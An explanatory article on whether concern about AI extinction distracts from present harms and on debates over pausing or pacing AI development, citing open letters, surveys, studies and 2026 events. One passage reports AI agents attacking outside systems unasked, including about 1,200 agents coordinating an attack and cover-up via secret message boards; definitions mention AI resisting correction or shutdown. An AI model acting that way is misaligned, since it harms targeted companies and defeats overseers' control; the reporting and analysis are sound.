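# Present harms, extinction risk and the pace of AI development

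## Two disputes about AI that are often run together

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its harms deserve attention first and about how fast companies should make it more capable. Some emphasize the damage AI does today, such as dangerous advice from chatbots or lost jobs, and others the chance that a future system kills everyone. On speed, opinions range from a complete stop to going as fast as possible. Commentators often merge the two disputes. They assume that anyone who fears extinction wants a halt and that anyone who talks about biased software thinks a halt is a distraction, but many people fit neither description.

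### The basic terms

*Near-term harms*, also called present harms, are the damage AI does now or will soon do. They include discrimination, fraud, insecure code, lost jobs and chatbot replies that endanger the person reading them. A California law, Senate Bill 243, requires chatbots to have better safeguards against suicide and to remind children that the chatbot isn't real, according to *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a 2025 newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Researchers have compiled longer lists of harms. One, cited in *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), has seven categories, including leaked personal data and the energy that training consumes.

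*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to it. People could use AI to kill on a vast scale, for example by designing a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than any natural one. Or an AI system could pursue aims that conflict with human survival and resist attempts to switch it off.

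*Existential risk* is broader than extinction risk because it also covers any permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, which makes the probabilities they quote ambiguous, because an estimate of existential risk may include futures in which people live on.

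*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The usual example of failure is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish, even with his food. A developer who gives a powerful system a slightly wrong goal has the same problem. The system also has a reason to resist correction, because being changed would make it less likely to reach that goal.

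*Frontier labs* are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Recursive self-improvement* is when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. For example, a model might write more efficient training code, and the model trained with it might write even better code. The mathematician Irving John Good described such a loop in 1965. People who expect *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, usually expect it to arise this way.

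A *pause* is a complete but temporary stop to training or research that makes AI more capable. *Pacing* means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. For example, a company that halts all such work for six months is pausing, while one that continues its research but delays *pretraining* (the first and usually largest stage of training a model) by a few weeks is pacing.

### Four positions, not two

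California has shown that a government can act on AI harms without limiting how fast capabilities grow. In the same season as the chatbot law, which deals with a present harm, the state adopted Senate Bill 53, which is aimed more at larger dangers. It requires AI companies to be transparent about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a way to report critical safety incidents.

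A ranking of AI's harms supports a view about the pace of development only with a further premise. Someone who puts present harms first has reason to want slower development if those harms grow with capability. If they come mainly from how companies sell and deploy existing systems, disclosure rules and liability would do more good than delay. Someone who fears extinction has reason to want a pause if it would lower the risk. But if that person expects a careless developer to take the lead while careful ones wait, they have reason to want the careful ones to stay ahead.

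Named people hold three of the four resulting positions. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. In remarks collected by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he cited present harms, saying AI will "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies". The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the same text because, by its developers' own account, the technology "has a significant chance to cause human extinction". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, put present harms first but did not ask for a slowdown. They refused to accept that "our only choice is how fast to run" and wanted rules on transparency and accountability.

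The remaining position, fear of extinction combined with a wish to keep careful developers ahead, is harder to attribute to anyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories of a 2023 statement about extinction. Their companies went on training stronger models. That conduct fits the position, but signing the statement was not the same as endorsing that view.

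| | Limit the growth of capabilities | Rely on other measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Present harms first** | Joseph Gordon-Levitt: objects to what AI products do to children and the public, and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence (Hardin) | Gebru and colleagues: want transparency rules and accountable companies |
| **Extinction risk first** | Stuart Russell: cites the chance of extinction, and signed the same call (Hardin) | Careful developers should stay in the lead. No one is named here: the heads of three labs signed the extinction statement (Center for AI Safety) while their companies kept building, which falls short of saying so |

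The left-hand column is a loose grouping. A ban on superintelligence would not affect most AI products, and Russell himself denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The ban belongs in that column because it would still cap AI capability.

Gordon-Levitt is not unusual. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, as well as the campaign group Pause AI. The text, which the campaign group Ekō hosts at *Say No To Reckless AI*, opens with companies replacing people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then demands a prohibition on superintelligence.

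Many people have answered only one of the two questions, and the disputes get merged when others guess their answer to the second. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who told an interviewer in 2024 that the focus on existential threats draws attention from "things that are really important right now". She did not comment in that remark on how fast AI should be developed. At a conference in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive advised the industry to "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), but his advice did not rank AI's harms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his call for a slowdown at the same conference, so at least one signer of the extinction statement now clearly belongs on the left of the table.

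Some researchers reject the choices these disputes present. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should cover bias and privacy as well as catastrophe, and that people should judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits, whichever camp it comes from. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing down can gain valuable time, but they object to treating it as the main defence, as they say some of the industry's strongest critics do. In their view, these critics share with many AI chief executives the belief that capability alone will decide what happens to society. Kapoor and his colleagues would put far more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

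*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence about why people take different positions. The study used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions voiced by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs on existential risk, compared with 37% on employment and 26% on human relationships. The disagreements over existential risk came mostly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they differ over how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The sample is limited to guests on one podcast, and the reasons they gave on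 air may not be the ones that persuaded them. Still, if the finding holds more widely, a person can change position by revising a forecast, without changing any values.

### The public statements, 2023 to 2025

The dispute over speed reached a wide public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The letter called on all labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check.

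The request in the open letter calling for a pause was narrower than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. The reasons for the pause were broad, though, and a single paragraph of the letter covers propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control over civilisation.

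More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed early on (Goudarzi, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2023), and the total later reached 31,810. Signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The labs did not stop, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) says that Silicon Valley "did not heed" the call.

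The research that the organisers cited included a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots" because it likens such models to parrots that repeat language without understanding it. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They named harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for their products' output.

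Margaret Mitchell also made the practical complaint, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". That objection holds whatever one thinks about extinction, because no one can verify that a lab has stopped at an undefined limit.

Gebru and Bender did not soften their views afterwards. Swoboda and colleagues report that in June 2023 Gebru questioned how much serious attention worries about existential risk deserve. In August 2026, Bender and Muldowney's *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* called the attempt to recognise AI's harms while making room for its responsible use an "untenable middle ground".

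On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, though Meta's leaders did not. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei.

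The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* proposed no pause, law or spending. Its stated purpose was to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many people took them seriously. Because it left out the pace of development, the heads of competing labs could sign it alongside Bengio, who had asked those same labs to stop training ten weeks earlier. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said at the launch that governments and industry had to deal with immediate risks too. Critics were unpersuaded, including some who ran AI companies. At the AI Safety Summit later that year, Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI developer Cohere, objected to the attention going to doomsday scenarios over immediate risks.

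On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than it had in 2023. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", with no end date, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably. Signers interpreted the statement somewhat differently. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, while Russell avoided the word "ban".

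The signatories were much more varied than before. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, and a later count on the institute's website is 134,015.

The institute released an opinion poll alongside the statement, and its president, Max Tegmark, summed it up by saying that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The figures Hardin gives support a weaker claim. Only 5% of respondents backed the existing, unregulated course of development, but the share who opposed building superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable was 64%, still a clear majority. Frontier labs nevertheless kept releasing stronger models through 2026.

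### The disputes return in 2026

In summer 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had attacked outside systems without being asked. The news renewed both disputes.

People who agreed on the facts disagreed about which kind of harm they showed. In ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety stressed that nobody knows how to make such strong models safe, while Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, saw cause for concern "but not in a science fiction-y way". Industry critics blamed the companies' security lapses, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objected to the word "rogue" because it humanises AI agents and hides other important issues.

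People inside the labs were talking about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Futrelle, 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*).

By September, leaders at the United Nations had called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their interest in pacing but wanted practical measures. His colleague at the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to a joint statement by heads of state with a narrower demand for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

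## Does concern about extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The *distraction argument* is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention, money or legislation away from the harms AI already causes. Melanie Mitchell made a short version of this complaint in 2024, and critics of the AI industry repeated it through the autumn of 2026. It is a claim about cause and effect, so people can test parts of it without first settling whether AI could kill everyone. Talk of extinction could be either distracting or harmless, whether or not the danger is real.

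### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks. And it leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI.
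2. If the talk has those effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.

The conclusion that talk of extinction distracts from present harms follows logically from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. Investment, for example, did rise, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains the rise better than talk of extinction does, since ChatGPT excited investors and also alarmed people about where the technology was heading. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms, which is possible, though they don't show that it happened.

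The second premise depends on attention being scarce. Blake Richards and three co-authors made the best case for that in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that people and institutions can only attend to so much, and that people take cues from each other about what to focus on, so public debate tends to gather around a few subjects. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which subject would get less attention. Attention to extinction might come at the expense of work on biased software, or of something unrelated to AI. It might also make people look harder at everything else AI does.

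Swoboda and colleagues judge the distraction claims "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from the training data, which someone worried about superintelligence may think does nothing to prevent a takeover. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Most of the paper's evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, before the current round of the dispute.

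The argument is easier to test as four narrower claims: that talk of extinction diverts public attention from present harms, that it diverts research effort and funding, that it diverts legislation, and that it helps companies shape regulation in their favour. Any one of these could be true without the others. For instance, companies could gain from fear of extinction even if the public worried about chatbots as much as before.

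### The argument in 2026

In September 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown in AI development within about a week of each other. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, declined to guess what they really believed, but wrote that warning about extinction gives them "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She also pointed out that the people who profit from the AI boom would probably profit from investment in AI safety too.

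Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, called the claims about extinction overblown. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She said they were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws.

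In a November podcast interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru explained how she thinks the sales pitch works. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every single human but AI could. Gebru hears a "coded message" in such warnings that the technology will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. On her account, the companies hold the view that careful developers should stay in the lead, and they hold it because it is profitable. She connected the latest warnings with the defence contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic want and with their plans to sell shares to the public.

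Several other critics made related charges. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender, another co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", had told the BBC in May that the companies were saying "look over here" to distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. The technology journalist Paris Marx, interviewed in Goodman's *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* (2026), blamed "a mix of science fiction and delusion". Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) accuses the industry of using a hyped-up apocalypse to misdirect its opponents and regulators.

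Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry imposed. The timing casts doubt on this. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which did much to spread the idea, came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. Gebru makes a narrower and more defensible claim, that wealthy backers of AI, such as Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn, have voiced this fear ever since they got involved.

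Her explanation of the latest warnings has a different weakness. She told Duran that the companies were "amping up this rhetoric" as share sales approached, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to hold those sales. If both outcomes fit the theory, neither is evidence for it. Lennard mentioned that AI stocks had fallen during the latest wave of warnings. A few days of falling prices are weak evidence, but they count somewhat against the view that the warnings exist to attract investors.

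On the same day as Lennard's column, The Nation published a reply of sorts by Futrelle, who drew two lessons from the summer's hacking incidents: be afraid, and regulate aggressively. In the worst case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used secret message boards they had built to plan an attack on the technology company Hugging Face, and then a cover-up. This was a present harm, because the agents broke into a real company's systems. Yet Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated it, thought it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". If she is even roughly right, the incident bears on both present harms and extinction risk. The Nation and The Intercept are both left-leaning, so this is partly an argument among the industry's critics.

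Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. In Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), he granted that there was plenty of reason to be cynical about the chief executives but said he thought their fear of losing control was sincere. That is a fair answer to people who call the fear a marketing trick, but it doesn't address Lennard's argument, which holds even if the executives are sincere.

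### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, whose paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, and published their hypotheses and methods for all three before collecting the data. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much participants worried about each kind of risk.

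The catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe, but their worry about immediate harms stayed as high as before. If the distraction argument were true of individual readers, worry about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones to begin with.

Because this was an experiment, it is good evidence of what the headlines caused, but reading a few headlines is very different from living through three years of news coverage. Worry is also a poor measure of attention, because a respondent can be very worried about extinction and biased software at once, while a newspaper editor has to choose which to put on the front page. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open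 questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulators. It discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible, and a survey of the public could not rule this out.

A second study did force people to choose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings about AI would move Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed these messages to 1,063 people. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent saw every message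 about three times on average.

Jobs scored highest, followed closely by children, and existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. It did better among 18-to-24-year-olds, but still ranked only fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons, such as that people tend to avoid reminders of death and have trouble relating to dangers nobody has lived through.

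This makes large-scale distraction less likely, since a message that hardly anyone finds compelling will probably not crowd out the others. But the researchers never checked whether reading about extinction made anyone care less about jobs, and choosing a message in an online survey is very different from signing a petition. The method also gives only relative scores, so the losing theme might still be persuasive in absolute terms. With only three messages per theme, a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been around zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. The fieldwork also predates the summer of 2026, when agents attacking real companies may have made loss of control feel less abstract.

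Search data support this. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain. Despite years of warnings about extinction, searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when press coverage of suicides linked to chatbots raised them. In the same researchers' earlier survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI as a whole ranked low among the problems that mattered to people, behind war, climate change and unemployment, among others. For most of the public, extinction risk and present harms from AI compete for attention mainly with other problems, rather than with each other.

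These researchers belong to the AI safety community and want governments to prevent catastrophe. They advise colleagues to campaign on jobs and children, because a public that cares about AI will support stronger rules of every kind. People who fear extinction are then spending their money to publicise present harms, which is close to the reverse of distraction. Someone who has worked on those harms for years could reasonably object to having them treated as a recruiting tool, but it is hard to call this approach neglect.

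An earlier analysis of Google searches, part of a 2023 review that Swoboda and colleagues rely on, covered the period when extinction was first in the news. Interest in algorithmic bias, and in most of the researchers and organisations known for work on present harms, rose after the spring of 2023. The review also estimated how far interest in existential risk drove interest in other subjects. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero. These figures measure cause and effect only if nothing unobserved drove both kinds of search. The reviewer, who works in AI governance and leans towards the extinction camp, admitted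 that something probably did.

### Research effort and funding

Researchers who study AI's present harms usually call their field AI ethics, while those who study loss of control call theirs AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often people in the two fields write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed.

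| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with at least two papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Roytburg and Miller mapped collaboration by linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of the links joined authors of the same type, a higher share than when they shuffled the labels or rewired the network at random. The links between types depended on very few people. Just 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of these links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of links within one type to 90.7%.

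The two fields are clearly separate, though perhaps less so than the headline number suggests. Half of the authors in the network counted as mixed because their papers used keywords from both lists, and different lists could change how many authors are classified. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, papers that researchers post online without formal review, so safety work that never reached a conference is missing.

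The separation between the two fields does not show that safety draws attention away from ethics. Both could grow while ignoring each other, and this study did not track funding or working hours. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction argument itself helps to keep the fields apart, because ethics researchers resent seeing known injustices put off until someone has solved a speculative problem. They also describe a complaint from the other side, that calls for "justice" are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Neither grievance appears in the co-authorship data, so both remain guesses about why the gap exists. The near-equal number of papers gives some reason to doubt that safety has displaced ethics, at least at these conferences. But Roytburg and Miller chose the venues, and two of the twelve specialise in ethics or fairness, so the balance in the wider field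 could be different.

Still, the gap between ethics and safety research has an overlooked drawback. The two groups may solve the same problem twice if they never read each other's work. Ethics researchers who want automated decisions to be transparent and safety researchers who try to interpret a model's internal workings are both dealing with software that nobody fully understands.

The 2023 review also looked at grants and found no sign that funders were abandoning work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford also gave Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies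 announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say how many years the money would cover.

These grants can't settle the question. The itemised grants came from only two donors, and foundations plan their awards months ahead, so a change in attitudes in the spring of 2023 may not have affected decisions by August. Nobody knows what the same organisations would have received without the extinction statement. The grants also don't show whether donors who might have supported ethics research chose safety from the start. They do make an immediate collapse in support unlikely, contrary to what some of the more heated warnings of 2023 might have suggested.

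The $200 million pledge was less than a hundredth of the $25.2 billion that went into generative AI in a single year. Roytburg and Miller argue that companies earn more from capability than from restraint, so the market pulls effort towards making models more useful. If researchers on either side are short of money or talent, they lose far more of it to the race to build better products than to the other side.

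### Legislation

In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that month, was an early test of this claim. It was the first major American policy since the extinction statement, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and liability for AI-generated content. But bills are easy to introduce, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

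The AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and equality. The organisers said that other international processes and national laws were better suited to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept this explanation and compare the summit to a climate summit, which concentrates on global warming even though air pollution is also serious. The comparison works only if someone is dealing with the other problems elsewhere, and a government can claim that as an excuse for not acting on them.

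California allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill might hold back innovation and overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues cite the veto as evidence that politicians were not fixated on the future. That evidence is weaker now, because a year later the state adopted Senate Bill 53, a law aimed at larger dangers. But it also adopted the chatbot law around the same time. Lawmakers acted on present harms both when a catastrophic-risk bill failed and when one succeeded, which would be unexpected if one kind of law regularly displaced the other.

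Counting laws doesn't show how many hours legislators spent on each bill, or whether the chatbot law would have been stronger if Senate Bill 53 hadn't been on the agenda. California is also unusual, because many AI companies are based there and its legislature passes a lot of technology laws.

Events in the autumn of 2026 are weaker evidence, and both sides can cite them. Futrelle reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, in which he warned about extinction, prompted a new round of demands in Washington. But in the same week Lennard described resistance to data centres and classroom AI, which suggests that local campaigns against present harms were making progress while extinction was in the headlines.

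### The regulatory capture charge

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gets the rules, or the officials who enforce them, to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Gebru told Democracy Now! that this "is what is actually happening". Two days before the interview, on 29 September 2026, executives from several AI companies had joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards, according to Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

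Talk of extinction could help the companies in three ways. It makes their executives look like the experts whom governments must consult. It supports the idea that only "the good guys" should build the most powerful systems, which would keep newcomers out. And it can steer lawmakers towards rules that cover only AI more capable than today's products. Swoboda and colleagues accept that last possibility in principle but say political leaders had not taken this approach.

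They find the charge unconvincing overall. Tobacco and energy executives gained influence over policy by playing down the dangers of their products, so exaggerating AI's dangers would be an odd way to avoid regulation. Frightened voters usually want more rules. Technology executives were also powerful before anyone in government talked about superintelligence, and academics, politicians and campaigners with nothing to sell signed the extinction statement alongside them. These are good points, but the tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks. Cigarette companies gained nothing by calling cigarettes deadly, whereas an AI company that calls AI deadly can present itself as the one careful enough to build it, which is the message Gebru describes.

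Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2024 complaint from OpenAI whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about risks. They take this as a sign that OpenAI preferred to suppress discussion of every kind of harm and was not using extinction as a distraction. But Gebru's main criticism is that AI companies avoid oversight, and an attempt to silence whistleblowers would support that criticism.

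Events in September 2026 are mixed evidence too. On the 23rd, Altman and Amodei asked for outside oversight, urging the United Nations Security Council to adopt international standards for AI. Six days later, Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the executives at the White House for the signing of a set of voluntary standards. This sequence fits Gebru's description of companies that talk about catastrophe and end up policing themselves, but it does not show that fear of extinction produced the outcome. A wish to beat other countries would explain light regulation at least as well. In the remarks that Goodman quotes, Trump praised the executives and promised to keep America's "very big lead". Nvidia's chief executive, who was also at the signing, had told the industry that same month to run as fast as it could.

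The lobbying itself would be better evidence. If the charge of regulatory capture is right, we would expect companies that warn loudly about extinction to be working to weaken liability for the products they sell now, and lawmakers who go along with them to cite extinction as their reason. Gebru wants companies held liable under existing laws, and Futrelle wants aggressive new regulation because he takes the danger seriously, so neither is satisfied by the voluntary standards.

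## How present harms and extinction risk are weighed against each other

Even if talk of extinction takes nothing away from work on present harms, a foundation with one grant to give still has to decide which problem to fund. A common way to compare the two is by *expected harm*, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The foundation can then estimate how much of that harm its money would prevent, but the result depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

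### The calculation

The comparison needs three estimates:

1. How likely the harm is.
2. How large it would be.
3. How much one more unit of effort, such as an extra $10 million, would reduce it. This is the problem's *tractability*.

About 8 billion people are alive today. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all of them, the expected death toll is 800 million. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000. These figures are averages over possible outcomes, not forecasts, since in this simple version either everyone dies or nobody does. They make it possible to compare a risk with a harm that is certain.

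Spending on a present harm can save more lives than spending on a 10% risk of extinction if the present harm is easier to reduce. Suppose an unsafe product will kill 10,000 people, and $10 million spent on enforcement would prevent a fifth of those deaths, saving 2,000 lives. Suppose the same money spent on alignment research would lower the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 lives in expectation. Enforcement would save 25 times as many, even though the expected harm from extinction is 80,000 times larger. If the research lowered the chance by one in a million instead, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, more than enforcement would. The two options would save the same number at one in four million.

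A regulator can count deaths before and after a recall, but no experiment will show whether a grant lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9999%. The grant could even raise the risk, for example if it funds a safety technique that makes models easier to sell and so speeds up the race to build stronger ones.

AI researchers also seem to separate how important a problem is from how tractable it is. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in October 2023 and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Of those who read a short argument about alignment, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

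Deaths are also a poor unit for most present harms. A death toll leaves out real losses, such as being turned down for a job by a biased program or having private messages leaked. A fair comparison would need a common scale, and people will disagree about how many leaked messages are as bad as one death.

### Whether future generations have to count

Critics often link fear of extinction to *longtermism*, which Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, a group that works on AI's effects on rights and democracy. But if the risk is high and near, the case for making extinction a priority doesn't need longtermism. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade would mean about 800 million expected deaths among people alive now. Someone who gives no weight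 to the unborn would still care about those deaths, provided that something useful could be done to prevent them.

If the risk of extinction is small, the argument for prioritizing it depends on counting future people. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, and many ordinary problems are worse than that. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the same chance adds a million lives to the expected loss. The argument also depends on future people if the risk is distant. A catastrophe 200 years away will kill nobody who is alive today, so a person who counts only the living has no reason to prevent it.

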